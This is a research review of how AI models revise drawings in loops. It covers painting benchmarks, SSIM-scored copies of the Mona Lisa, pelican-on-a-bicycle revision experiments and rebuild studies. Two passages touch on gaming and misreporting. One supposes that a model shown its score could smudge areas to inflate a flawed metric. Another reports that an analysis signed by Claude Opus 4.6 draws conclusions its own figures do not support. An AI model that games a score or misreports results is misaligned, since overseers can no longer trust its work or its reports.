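Newer models still have trouble. In *Paint What You See*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to copy 110 pictures one stroke at a time, with the original and the current canvas in view. They scored each copy's similarity to the original from 0 to 1, based on structure, colour and edges. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.535, almost the same as filling the whole canvas with the picture's average colour (0.534). A program built for painting reached 0.665 with a comparable number of strokes, so better copies were possible.

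Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that painted the elephant, averaged 0.478 at its best point in each painting and 0.447 at the end. A blank white canvas scores 0.446. GPT-5.5 fell further, from 0.499 to 0.426, which is below the blank canvas. The models had to keep painting for a fixed number of steps, which makes some decline more likely, and choosing the best moment in each run inflates the peak score. Even so, the closed commercial models reached their peak within the first tenth of the steps, and looking at the canvas after that brought no further improvement.

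Poor aim cannot be the whole explanation, because some models control a line well when the goal is simple. When Liu and colleagues asked for an outline around a circle, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 0.919 out of 1 for overlap with the target, while Sonnet 4.6's scored 0.521. Better aim might have helped Sonnet with the parrot, but the model would still have needed to recognize when to stop.

### Would an undo button have helped?

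Laverty's painter could not remove the squiggle, and covering it was awkward because lines could be at most 10 pixels thick. Covering a patch of 100 by 100 pixels would take ten parallel lines or one long zigzag.

But models often ignore an undo button when they have one. In a separate set of five tasks, which included outlining objects, writing "hello" and drawing a path through a maze, Liu and colleagues let the models undo their strokes. Sonnet 4.6 undid a stroke once across all five tasks, even though 93% of its moves in the mazes were invalid.

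Claude Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem. Outside the mazes, it kept drawing and removing strokes, using undo 124 times, and it scored zero on the circle. GPT-5.5 got the best result, solving the simpler maze perfectly after 25 undos. The program flagged every line that hit a wall, so GPT-5.5 did not have to find those mistakes itself, whereas a model painting a parrot would have to find a misplaced wing without such a signal.

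The models in Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's study could undo an action or erase by painting in white, but they used undo in only 23% of the drawings and erasing in 9%. One undo removed every stroke from the last tool call, including good ones, so Gemini 3.8 Flash undid the whole group and redrew it with adjustments. Claude Fable 5 sometimes drew and undid repeatedly, and in one trial removed everything and declared the drawing finished.

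### A short memory and a critic who knows the subject

The painting model sees the whole canvas but little of its history. If the program writes one strategy note per round, five notes cover only the last 25 strokes at the default setting. By stroke 400, the model may no longer have any record of what stroke 310 was meant to represent.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested the effect of this kind of context by giving GPT-5.6 Luna different information while it made 240 drawings. Showing it the current canvas raised the average creativity score, assigned by a program, from 0.77 to 0.84. A list of recent tool calls made no difference, and a strip of earlier canvases lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.80. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more history would have saved the elephant, because the scoring program tends to favour drawings with more ink, and half of the drawings in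 the main study took only 6 to 13 rounds, so there was little history to forget.

The critic is a more likely source of trouble. It is told which artist and aims to look for, and people told to expect an elephant will often see one in a muddled picture. A reader called jamilton raised this in the online discussion of Laverty's post and suggested adding a description from a model that had not seen the prompt. If that model described the picture as "an elephant" at stroke 300 and "some faces and a bird" at stroke 450, the change would be a useful warning.

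The score also measures style, which gives the model little incentive to preserve the elephant's outline. The example feedback in Laverty's documentation tells the painter to "Add more swirling patterns typical of Van Gogh", and advice like this encourages further strokes. Telling a model that clarity matters can make its drawings much easier to recognise. In Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's study, people rated GPT-5.6 Luna's drawings 0.35 out of 1 for recognisability under the usual instructions. The rating rose to 0.52 when the instructions said that a viewer must be able to identify the subject without being told.

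### Fifty strokes at a time

Laverty also had Mistral Large paint in batches of 5 strokes and in batches of 50. The larger batches gave the better picture, although the model looked at the canvas less often. A painting of 450 strokes takes 90 rounds in batches of 5 and 9 in batches of 50.

Batch size changes several things besides how often the model looks at its work, so the improvement with larger batches doesn't show that looking did harm. With 50 strokes, the model can plan a whole animal in one reply, with all the coordinates in the same piece of text, whereas with 5 it may have to stop after one ear and work out from the image how to continue. The larger batch also means that the critic intervenes a tenth as often and that the five strategy notes cover 250 strokes instead of 25. Any of these differences, or luck, could explain the improvement.

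Differences between models also complicate the matter. The table shows averages from Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender's study, in which the models chose how much to draw before looking again. Twelve people rated each drawing, and the ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Marks per round | Rounds | Creativity | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
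| Claude Opus 5 | 2.2 | 72.9 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.3 | 12.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 6.4 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Across all 2,100 drawings, those with more marks per round tended to get higher creativity ratings (a correlation of 0.59). Within each model's drawings, the correlation averaged only 0.06. So models that draw more creatively tend to use bigger batches, but there is little sign that a bigger batch improves a given model's drawing. Qwen3.5-9B used the biggest batches and did badly. The batches in these drawings were much smaller than Laverty's 50, so a benefit at that size is still possible. To test this, one model would need to make many paintings at each batch size, with the same number of strokes in every painting and judges who don't know which batch size was used.

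### One shot or small steps

Laverty concludes that language models do better when they produce something in one shot than when they build it in small steps. The elephant and the Mistral paintings fit this conclusion but don't test it, because both Mistral paintings came from a loop.

SketchAgent normally writes its entire list of strokes in one reply, and gets the canvas back only when a user asks for a change or draws alongside it. It labels each stroke and draws in a sensible order, such as a body, then a head, then a left eye. Among its sketches of four to seven strokes, each added stroke generally made the subject easier for a classifier to recognise. But because SketchAgent plans all the strokes together by default, this is not evidence that drawing a few strokes at a time helps. *Doodle Agent* (Cao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) sends the model its canvas at every step, but leaves the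 subject open, so there is no intended picture to compare the doodle with.

Some of the apparent advantage of working in one shot may also come from the models' familiarity with the drawing language. Models asked for a picture in one go often write SVG, which they have probably seen a lot of in training, while Laverty's painter has to use an unfamiliar set of strokes. When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender let GPT-5.6 Luna write SVG instead of using their drawing tools, its average creativity rating rose from 0.61 to 0.68.

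The stronger claim, that looking at the canvas makes pictures worse, conflicts with two results. GPT-5.6 Luna did better when it could see its canvas, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better with the canvas in view in the checklist test by Zhou and colleagues. Laverty's observation is more plausible if it is limited to long runs of small, permanent changes by the models available in early 2026.

Laverty compares the paintings to codebases, which also grow through many small changes to existing work. The comparison is partly reasonable, since a poor early decision in a program can affect everything built on it. But programmers can run tests to find what broke, replace one function without changing the others, and return to an earlier version. Laverty's program also saves every canvas, so the 300-stroke elephant should still be on disk, but the painting model has no command to return to it.

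## Copying the Mona Lisa with coloured pencils

That Laverty's elephant got worse was one person's opinion. In July 2026, the startup TryAI ran a similar experiment that also scored each drawing as it progressed. TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 (from Elon Musk's AI company) copied the Mona Lisa and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and drew five more scenes from written prompts. Each model drew each picture once, for a total of 28 drawings.

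This was another small, informal experiment. TryAI calls its tasks deliberately fuzzy and writes that they "are not objective tests of model capability".

### Pencils, a smudger and an eraser

The models drew with digital pencils. They could choose a colour, tip width and pressure, then lay down a batch of strokes, lines, outlines or dots. Lower pressure gave a fainter mark. They could not fill an area with solid colour, so they had to build up tone in layers, as with real pencils. A smudging tool blended everything inside a rectangle. The models could look at the target painting again at any time, and could use a separate command to see their own canvas.

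Unlike Laverty's painter, these models could remove a mark. One tool turned a region back to white and another cleared the whole page. But erasing a misplaced eye also erases the cheek shading beneath it, which the model then has to redraw. TryAI's list of tools includes no command to restore an earlier version of the page.

### What the score measures

TryAI scored the copies of the two paintings by structural similarity, or SSIM. Engineers developed SSIM to estimate how much damage compression does to an image. A program moves a small window across both pictures, compares the two patches of pixels at each position, and averages the results. In its usual form, the score for one pair of patches is

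SSIM = (2*mn* + *C*₁) / (*m*² + *n*² + *C*₁) × (2*k* + *C*₂) / (*v* + *w* + *C*₂)

Here *m* and *n* are the average brightness of the patch in the drawing and in the target, and *v* and *w* are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance *k* is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places, and negative when one is light where the other is dark. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and a patch with light and dark reversed can score close to −1.

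A few invented patches show how this works. All have an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the first fraction is 1 and only the second matters. *C*₂ has its usual value of 58.5, and the stripes alternate between 50 and 150.

| Target | Drawing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | The same stripes | 1.00 |
| Stripes | The same stripes at a fifth of the contrast | 0.40 |
| Stripes | Plain grey | 0.02 |
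| Stripes | The same stripes, shifted so that light falls on dark | −0.98 |
| Plain grey | Pencil hatching between 80 and 120 | 0.13 |
| Plain grey | The hatching smudged to between 95 and 105 | 0.70 |

A person would probably call the shifted stripes a much better copy than the plain grey, but they score far lower. In the same way, a carefully drawn eyelid that is a few pixels too high can score lower than a vague smudge, so a model risks less by leaving the area vague.

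The last two rows are about smooth areas, such as skin or sky. Coloured pencils make tones by hatching, which most people would accept as part of the technique. But hatching lowers the SSIM score because it differs from the painting, and smudging the strokes together raises the score a lot without making the drawing a better likeness.

SSIM also does not take into account what a picture shows. Every window counts equally in the average, so the Mona Lisa's face, which covers a small part of the panel, affects the score less than the landscape and the dark clothing. The usual version does not measure colour either.

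*Four AI Models Attempt to Draw the Mona Lisa and Other Artworks* (2026), an automatic summary of TryAI's post, credits Gemini with the highest peak score on the Mona Lisa but ranks GPT-5.6 Sol's drawings first for quality and Claude Fable 5's second. The score and the visual judgement therefore seem to favour different models, though they don't cover quite the same thing. The peak score is for a single moment in one drawing, while the quality ranking is for the finished work.

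### Eight drawings that ended below their best

The program computed a score every time a model looked at its canvas. According to the IBM Think newsletter article *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026), all eight scored drawings finished with a lower score than they had reached earlier.

More detail is available for two of the eight, both copies of the Mona Lisa. Gemini looked at its drawing 22 times. Its score peaked at about the fifth look and had fallen by the last. Fable 5 looked 27 times, and its score hardly changed after the fifth. IBM Think quotes TryAI's conclusion: "More reviewing did not translate into a better finish."

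The loss from over-revision is easy to define when there is a score for every version:

loss = best score − final score

In the automatic summary, Gemini's score fell from a peak of 0.449 to a final 0.337, a loss of 0.112, or a quarter of the peak. Fable 5's loss was presumably much smaller, since its curve was nearly flat, but both drawings count equally in the eight out of eight.

Fable 5's seven drawings cost $160.58, or about $23 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $7.74, or about $1.11 each. If each round of looking and drawing cost about the same for Fable 5's Mona Lisa, roughly four fifths of the money spent on that picture went on work that did not change its score.

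Grok 4.5 wasted effort differently. It made 1,349 tool calls over its seven drawings, which TryAI called "basically garbage". IBM Think reports that 65% of the calls only adjusted settings, which leaves about 470, or 67 per picture, for drawing, smudging, erasing and looking. A high number of actions is therefore weak evidence that a model revised much, because picking up a different pencil counts as an action.

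### How much of the decline could be chance?

The final score can never exceed the best score, so we should expect some drop from best to final whenever there are many versions. SSIM always gives the same canvas the same score, so the measurement has no noise. But the canvas changes between looks, and some changes will raise or lower the score just because of where a batch of strokes happened to land.

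If each round of edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of earlier rounds, the last of 22 looks would have the highest score in only about 12% of drawings. If all eight drawings had 22 looks, the chance that every one ended below its peak would be about 35%. That chance would be 69% if the score instead varied around a fixed level, so that any of the 22 looks was equally likely to be the best.

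The main result is therefore weak evidence that looking and revising made the drawings worse. It is better evidence against steady improvement, because if each round had made the drawing a little more like the painting, most of the eight should have ended at or near their best.

Gemini's curve looks more like a real decline, though it isn't conclusive either. A score that changed at random would peak by the fifth of 22 looks in about 31% of drawings. The size of the drop is more informative, but only in comparison with the usual change between two looks. Random changes partly cancel out, so over 17 rounds they typically add up to only about four times the size of a single change. Gemini's drop of 0.112 would therefore be unremarkable if its score typically moved by 0.03 between looks, but hard to explain by chance if it typically moved by 0.005.

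More runs would show whether the decline is real or due to chance. A researcher could have Gemini copy the Mona Lisa 20 times and average the scores at the first look, the second look and so on. Chance ups and downs would largely cancel, while a real decline would remain in the average. Aligning the runs at their individual peaks instead would always produce a decline, even from random numbers.

Restarting from a saved canvas could test Laverty's suspicion about one bad stroke, and it would work here too. If most continuations from Gemini's fifth look end with a lower score than the canvas had at that point, Gemini's later revisions make the drawing worse.

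The early peaks in the much larger copying test by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of a plateau, although those models had to keep painting for a fixed number of steps. TryAI's models chose when to look, and the number of looks varied, which suggests that they kept revising by choice rather than on a fixed schedule.

TryAI had no comparison group that drew with the canvas hidden, so we can't conclude that the models would have done better without looking. Gemini's score peaked at about the fifth look. The earlier looks may have helped, or the score may have risen simply because there was more on the page.

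### Saving every version

A simple program could remove the loss, whatever its cause. It would save the canvas and its score at every look and return the highest-scoring version at the end, so the loss would always be zero by definition. Gemini's Mona Lisa would then have finished at 0.449.

The model doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the saved copies. This matters because models often leave an undo command unused.

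Saving versions doesn't save money, because the model still does all the later work. To save money, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, such as after three looks without a new best score. If Gemini's score climbed fairly steadily up to the fifth version, this rule would have stopped it at its eighth look and kept the fifth version. Such a rule can stop too early when a drawing has to get worse before it gets better. For example, erasing a badly placed face lowers the score until the new face is done. Developers can also train a model to judge when to stop, but that takes more work.

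All of this depends on whether SSIM matches what people prefer. A program that keeps the version with the highest SSIM will keep a blurry Mona Lisa over a sharper one with a slightly misplaced mouth, even if every human viewer prefers the sharper one. Gemini's later strokes may have added detail that people would like but that lowered the score. In that case, the 0.112 drop would partly reflect an improvement, which restoring the fifth version would undo. A simple test would be to show people the fifth and last canvases side by side, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer.

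The method also needs a score. Twenty of the 28 drawings had no original to compare them with, so nobody can calculate how much they lost. One of the prompts that IBM Think mentions, for example, was a tabby cat asleep on a windowsill. A person or another model would have to choose the best version of the cat, and either can make mistakes.

### Did the models know their scores?

If a model receives its score along with the image, it can notice a decline from 0.44 to 0.40 by comparing the numbers, without judging the likeness itself. According to TryAI's list of tools, the program scores the drawing when the model views the canvas, but it is unclear whether the model receives the score.

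If a model saw its score fall and still went on for another dozen looks, it was either ignoring a clear signal or unable to restore the earlier canvas. An undo command might then have been enough. If it saw only the picture, it may never have noticed any decline, and an undo command would not have helped.

Showing a model its score could also change how it draws. A model trying to raise the score could reasonably smudge large areas, for the reasons given in the table of patches. We would then learn something about how models pursue a flawed score, and less about how well they judge their own work.

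### One run, one set of instructions

The remaining objections mostly concern the comparison between models. Each model drew each picture only once, so a lucky start could have put one ahead for the whole drawing. All the models also used the same prompt and tools, which may have suited some better than others. Grok's constant changes of settings, for example, could be partly due to a poor fit with these tools. Running each model several times, with two or three versions of the instructions, would show how much its rank depends on luck and on the instructions.

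The four models are also a selected group. TryAI tested some open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found them unusable for this task. Several returned a blank canvas.

TryAI sells access to the models it compares, and its post links to their pages. A story about famous models ruining the Mona Lisa is good publicity for the company whichever model wins, so a duller result might not have received as much attention. But that is no reason to think the numbers are false. TryAI published its program and the full transcripts of the copies, so anyone willing to pay for the model calls can repeat the experiment.

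Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models, and the results may already be dated. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that leading models released in the second half of 2026 tend to be much better at visual reasoning and design than earlier ones. Willison's main example is a poster about the kakapo, a flightless parrot. Gemini 4 Neon drew the poster as SVG code in a web tool that did not show the model the result. Some of the text overflowed its frame, and the model could fix it only after Willison sent screenshots. Anyone can keep an earlier version of a drawing like this just by saving a text file.

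## Revising a first draft or deleting it

Models that draw in code can change or discard anything they have made, and two experiments looked at how they do this. Robert Glaser asked models to keep improving a drawing until they were satisfied. In a project called Model Theory, the instruction was to delete the first attempt and build another.

### Pelicans in three to six passes

For years, Willison has tested new language models by asking for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model normally gets one attempt and never sees the result. Glaser (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, gave seven models the same request but had each one convert its SVG to an image in the Chrome browser, look at the image, improve the code and repeat. Glaser gave them no advice about anatomy or mechanics, to find out what they would choose to fix.

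| Model | Passes | Main changes, by Glaser's account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 3 | A glow around the sun; the bicycle still broken |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 3 | More spokes, clouds, a smile; legs and pedals moved |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | A chain, more spokes, better proportions, arms on the handlebars, a plate of fish |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Shadows, movement marks, tidier spokes and arms |
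| GPT-5 | 5 | Better proportions, clearer shapes |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | More layers on an already confused pelican |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | Proper legs and feet |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | A new pose, with the bicycle turned and the two rearranged |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the basic arrangement. The others kept their first composition and adjusted it or added to it. Glaser was most impressed by Opus 4.1's chain, which runs from the pedals to the rear wheel and so suggests some grasp of how a bicycle works. GPT-5-Codex began with what Glaser calls a layer cake of pelican parts, and its revisions made the drawing more elaborate.

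Willison (2025) also described the Opus 4.1 drawings, the first of which had a bicycle of the wrong shape. The last had more spokes, visible pedals, a water bottle, some fish and a red line on the head that made the pelican look a bit like a chicken. Willison does not list a corrected frame among the changes. In a similar experiment a few months earlier, Willison had been surprised by how little the loop improved the drawings.

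Adding detail is an easy way to follow an instruction to improve something. Adding a cloud takes one or two new shapes and leaves the rest of the picture alone, while seating the pelican properly means changing the body, legs and wings together. Extra detail also makes it look as if more work went into the last picture than the first, which may influence whoever compares them.

This was another small, informal experiment. Glaser ran each setting once and was the only judge of the pictures, and knew which came first. Glaser writes that none of the models stopped when they should have, but the post compares only the first and last versions, so one in between may be better. The models saved an image at every pass, so other people could still rate the images without knowing their order.

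### A pelican that floated for four versions

Glaser later repeated the test with two newer models. The post on Claude Opus 4.5 includes the model's comments on each of its six versions, and two complaints recur in them.

| Version | Pelican on the seat | Wing on the handlebars | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floating | Not gripping | |
| 2 | Floating | Disconnected | Bigger pouch, a chain |
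| 3 | Floating | Not clearly gripping | Tail feathers; the chain disappears |
| 4 | Slightly floating | A blob | Motion lines, clouds, sun rays, grass |
| 5 | More clearly seated | Still blobby | Crest feathers, an eyebrow |
| 6 | Seated | Wrapped around the bar | Wider picture, so that the beak fits |

When Opus 4.5 saw the first version, it identified the two main faults, the floating pelican and the badly drawn wing, but it didn't fix the first until the fifth version or the second until the sixth. Meanwhile, it added scenery, which created a new problem when the pelican's head overlapped the sun. It never mentioned the missing chain, which Glaser noticed, and it didn't list the cut-off beak as a fault until it reported fixing it.

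Glaser thought the final drawing was much better than the first, with a better frame and feet on the pedals. The loop improved the drawing slowly, and stopping after two or three rounds would have left the pelican in the air.

Gemini 3 Pro went through ten versions, and Glaser declared it the clear winner before Opus 4.5 came out. By its own account, it had improved the bicycle, the pelican's neck and the reach of its wing by version 5. The other five versions went mostly on two extras that nobody had requested, motion lines and a helmet. It added the motion lines in version 6 but did not draw them correctly until version 10. It tried to add the helmet in version 7 but left it out of the code.

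### Build, criticise, delete, rebuild

Model Theory lets models build whatever they like for a web browser and publishes the results as exhibits. The early exhibits looked much alike. Most had dark backgrounds and used Canvas 2D, a browser feature for painting pixels onto a flat surface.

In 2026, the project tested whether a second attempt would break this habit. Model Theory's *Sterile Replication* reports 353 exhibits by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model worked in an empty folder, with no other exhibits to copy. In 174 sessions, the model built only one exhibit. In the other 179, the model built a draft, answered four critical questions about it, deleted everything and started again.

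Canvas 2D appeared in 74.7% of the single builds and 39.1% of the rebuilt exhibits. The last column below shows each model's drop as a share of its starting figure.

| Model | Single build | Rebuilt | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 25.0% | 65.0 | 72% |
| GPT 5.2 | 29.6% | 10.2% | 19.5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 81.7% | 18.3 | 18% |

The model with the shallowest critique changed its work the most. Gemini criticised its draft only in its reasoning, and mostly described the process of criticising. Claude usually wrote a structured list and named the technology it had defaulted to in 97% of sessions, but still used Canvas 2D again in most of its rebuilt exhibits. GPT typically wrote a single sentence.

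The project concludes that deleting and redoing the work matters more than the quality of the critique. Three models are too few to establish that. GPT's relative fall was also nearly as large as Gemini's, and GPT had less room to fall in points. More importantly, every model in the rebuilding group received both the questions and the order to delete, so the design cannot separate their effects. A third group that rebuilt without criticising would have helped to separate them. Only 68% of Gemini's sessions deleted the files, so comparing those sessions with the rest would be a first step.

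Rebuilding also changed the exhibits' titles, backgrounds and program lengths. Without rebuilding, Claude titled 22 of 60 exhibits "Drift". After rebuilding, its titles were more varied, but the most common ones, "Erosion", "Watershed" and "Substrate", still sound related. The share of dark backgrounds fell only from 99.4% to 82.7%. The other two models wrote longer programs, but GPT's became a fifth shorter, falling from an average of 972 lines to 774, so starting again doesn't always add detail in the way Glaser observed.

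### Different, and possibly no better

Nobody rated the exhibits for quality. Canvas 2D is a good way to make browser art, and an exhibit that uses something else may be worse. The fall from 74.7% to 39.1% shows that models can move away from their first idea when told to rebuild, which is useful to someone who wants variety. Glaser's test does concern quality, but it relies on one person's opinion.

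The analysis on the project's website is signed by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models under study, and describes an automated process with some manual review. Some of its conclusions don't match its figures. It states that rebuilding had the same effect whether or not the models could see the gallery. The rebuilt exhibits used Canvas 2D about equally often in both conditions, but its use fell by about 9 points with the gallery in view (from 50.7% to 41.3%) and by about 36 points without it (from 74.7% to 39.1%). With 150 exhibits in each group, a difference of 9 points would arise by chance about one time in ten.

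The 50.7% and 41.3% come from an earlier batch of 750 exhibits, described in Model Theory's *Can You Prompt Your Way Out of Creative Convergence?*. That batch also included prompts meant to change the first build. Banning Canvas 2D, dark backgrounds and particle effects cut the use of Canvas 2D to 1.3%, far lower than rebuilding did. In the Self-Refine test, too, a clear first prompt had improved the concept-covering texts more than revision did. Unlike rebuilding, though, a ban requires someone to know beforehand what to avoid.

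The project also reports that telling models about their habit did not help, since 60% of the exhibits in that group still used Canvas 2D. However, it is unclear whether the prompt mentioned the habit. One passage says the prompt described how similar the earlier exhibits were, but another passage and a second account of the batch say it contained fuller descriptions of the available technologies.

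Rebuilding made Claude repeat one title less often. It called 14 of its 50 ordinary exhibits "Tidal Memory", compared with 1 of the 50 that it rebuilt. Rebuilding sessions took almost twice as long, 341 seconds on average instead of 185, so a fair test of quality would compare rebuilding with independent attempts given the same total time.

### Why the first draft stays

The models in Glaser's test may have kept their compositions because of anchoring, where a first draft makes later ones resemble it. A complete pelican in the input may make a model more likely to draw a similar one, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the running-sum experiment.

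But the draft's presence cannot be the whole explanation. Deleting a file does not normally remove its code from the conversation, so the models that rebuilt their work in Model Theory's test probably still had their first drafts in their input, yet Gemini's new version was very different from its draft. The instructions also differed. Glaser told the models to improve the existing SVG, which suggests keeping it, while Model Theory told them to start over.

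A model may repeat a composition across revisions without being anchored to its first draft. If it draws nearly the same pelican every time it starts fresh, six similar versions in a row are unsurprising. Claude's 60 single builds all used Canvas 2D, though none had an earlier draft to follow. Measuring anchoring would require comparing the changes within a loop with the differences between independent first drafts, which Glaser's single runs don't allow.

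Some evidence suggests that models revise their own drafts less well than other models' drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, had models revise short texts to an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. A program reported every remaining fault after each of up to eight revisions. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with 76.2% of its own drafts and 81% to 85% of those by three other small models. The other three also did better with Llama's drafts than with their own. Since the advantage ran in both directions, easier drafts from one model can't fully explain it. But for one of the three, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points.

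In failed runs, the models also tended to repeat earlier outputs word for word. Jiang and colleagues tried removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft. This changed how often the models escaped the repetition but did not reliably improve their final success.

Redrawing the whole picture each round can produce more invalid images than drawing it once. Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, compared a single SVG drawing with three kinds of revision loop, using two small Qwen3.5 models. When the models drew from a written prompt without restrictions on the code, 83.7% of the single drawings produced a valid image, compared with 47.5% when the model rewrote the whole picture each round and 18.0% when it replaced pieces of code. When the model only specified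 an element's properties and a program wrote the code, 78.5% were valid. Among the valid images, none of the loops matched the prompt better than the single drawing did.

### Seeing a flaw and fixing it

A fault can survive a round of revision because the model misses it, works on something else instead, or tries to fix it and fails. The chain missing from Opus 4.5's drawing looks like a fault the model missed. The pelican's floating body could have either of the other two causes, and the code for each version would help show which. If the gap between the pelican and the saddle stayed the same across versions, the model was working on other things, whereas a gap that kept changing without closing would suggest failed repairs.

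Even the best models misread simple images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries at a question and its close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

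That 73% is a share of the errors, not of the images. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that had already tripped at least one model, so its results are weak evidence of how often errors occur in ordinary use. The exam also has no drawing tasks. The stricter score is still relevant to a loop, because the model has to read its picture correctly many times in a row. If it judged one feature correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right six times in a row about 83% of the time.

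Other recent tests found similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), counting was the hardest ability. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 62% of counting questions in every run, along with about a quarter of the questions on recognising contours. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The most common single failure was missing the decisive visual clue.

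If a model has already named a fault, poor vision does not explain why it leaves the fault uncorrected. Strong models can follow precise corrections, at least in text. When Jiang and colleagues gave models exact fault reports, GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0% and the smallest model in 17.4%. But "the pelican is floating" is a much vaguer report than "delete seven words", because the model still has to work out which shapes to move, in which direction and how far.

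Perlman and colleagues suspect that their small models failed at this step, tracing a visible flaw to the code behind it. The step is harder when one line of code affects several parts of the image. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) calls this visual repair coupling. In one of its web-page examples, a model trying to correct a grey bar changed the page's scale and the colour of another box. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web programming, found that repairs failed mainly because they left the original defect in place. Very large edits often broke things that had worked.

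A plain description of a fault is sometimes enough for a model to fix it. In April 2026, Willison asked GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, to draw a pelican, and it added an animation that sent the bird into a corner of the screen. The model had not seen the result. Willison described the problem in one sentence, though he named the wrong corner. GLM-5.1 then identified a conflict between two ways of positioning shapes, and its new code fixed the fault. The model could repair the animation but needed to be told that something was wrong, which a separate critic can do.

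### What newer models draw at the first attempt

Opus 4.5, from November 2025, appears to be the newest model with a published repeat of Glaser's loop. First drafts have improved a great deal since then. Willison (2026) found a good bicycle and a good pelican in GPT-6.2 Astra's best single drawing, with the feet on the correct sides of the frame and a wing on the handlebars. Gemini 4 Carbon added a sailor's hat and a fish in a basket. These models' first drafts avoid many of the mistakes that Opus 4.5 needed five or six versions to fix.

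First drafts still have faults. The pouch on Claude Fable 5.2's pelican did not quite line up with the beak, Kimi K3.1 Pro put both legs on the same side of the frame, and GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that probably couldn't steer. A revision loop might catch these faults, but it now has less to repair and could damage more good work.

The improvement could be narrower than it looks if developers trained their models on the famous request for a pelican on a bicycle. Castillo looked for signs of this in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* by asking seven models to draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, three times each. The pelican ranked sixth of the eight animals, and pelicans on bicycles were rated no better than the models' other drawings would predict. Two other language models helped judge the pictures, so some of the weaknesses models have in seeing images also affect the ratings.

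Models also revise some of their work before producing a picture. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) published parts of the model's reasoning at its highest effort setting. Fable 5.1 worked out from the coordinates that the beak would collide with a helmet, so it made the helmet smaller. It moved a control point to correct the lean of the front fork. It considered adding a bell and highlights on the tyres, but left them out as unnecessary. Willison thought the result was the best pelican by any Anthropic model so far. It took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30, compared with 24 seconds and 10 cents at the lowest setting.

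All of this is still one-shot generation. Fable 5.1 could check for overlaps by arithmetic, which may suit a reasoning model better than looking for them in an image. A rendering would still show things that are hard to calculate, such as whether the bird looks like a pelican.

Willison has also improved a pelican over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and the 3D program Blender, but the requests came from Willison, who first asked for a background and "a lot of flair", then for something "a whole lot better". The final scene had balloons, bunting, palm trees and a row of beach huts.

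## Training a model to look at its drawing as it goes

In Willison's Blender session, a person looked at each picture and decided what to ask for next. In 2026, several research groups trained models to do this themselves. The general-purpose models in the earlier drawing experiments could already write drawing code and describe images, but they may have had little practice at looking at a half-finished drawing and working out the next line of code.

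Render-in-the-Loop, which Liang and colleagues published in April 2026, provides that practice. They fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Turning finished drawings into lessons

The examples came from about 850,000 SVG files, 650,000 of them icons and the rest illustrations. A finished file doesn't record what the picture looked like halfway through, so Liang and colleagues cut each file into fragments and rendered the canvas after each one. The resulting training sequences alternate between code and canvases until the end signal.

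The files had only about four paths each. A path in SVG is a list of pen movements, and one path can hold several separate shapes. In a drawing of a projector, for example, the body, the lens and the beams of light were in the same path, so the model would have seen them appear at once. To give the model more intermediate canvases, Liang and colleagues split paths wherever the pen lifts and moves elsewhere.

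Some shapes have to stay in one path. The hole in a ring is a second shape inside the first, and would become a solid disc if it had its own path. Overlapping see-through shapes would change colour where they overlap if they were painted separately. After splitting, the average file had six paths, so the model got about two more looks per drawing and had less code to write before each one.

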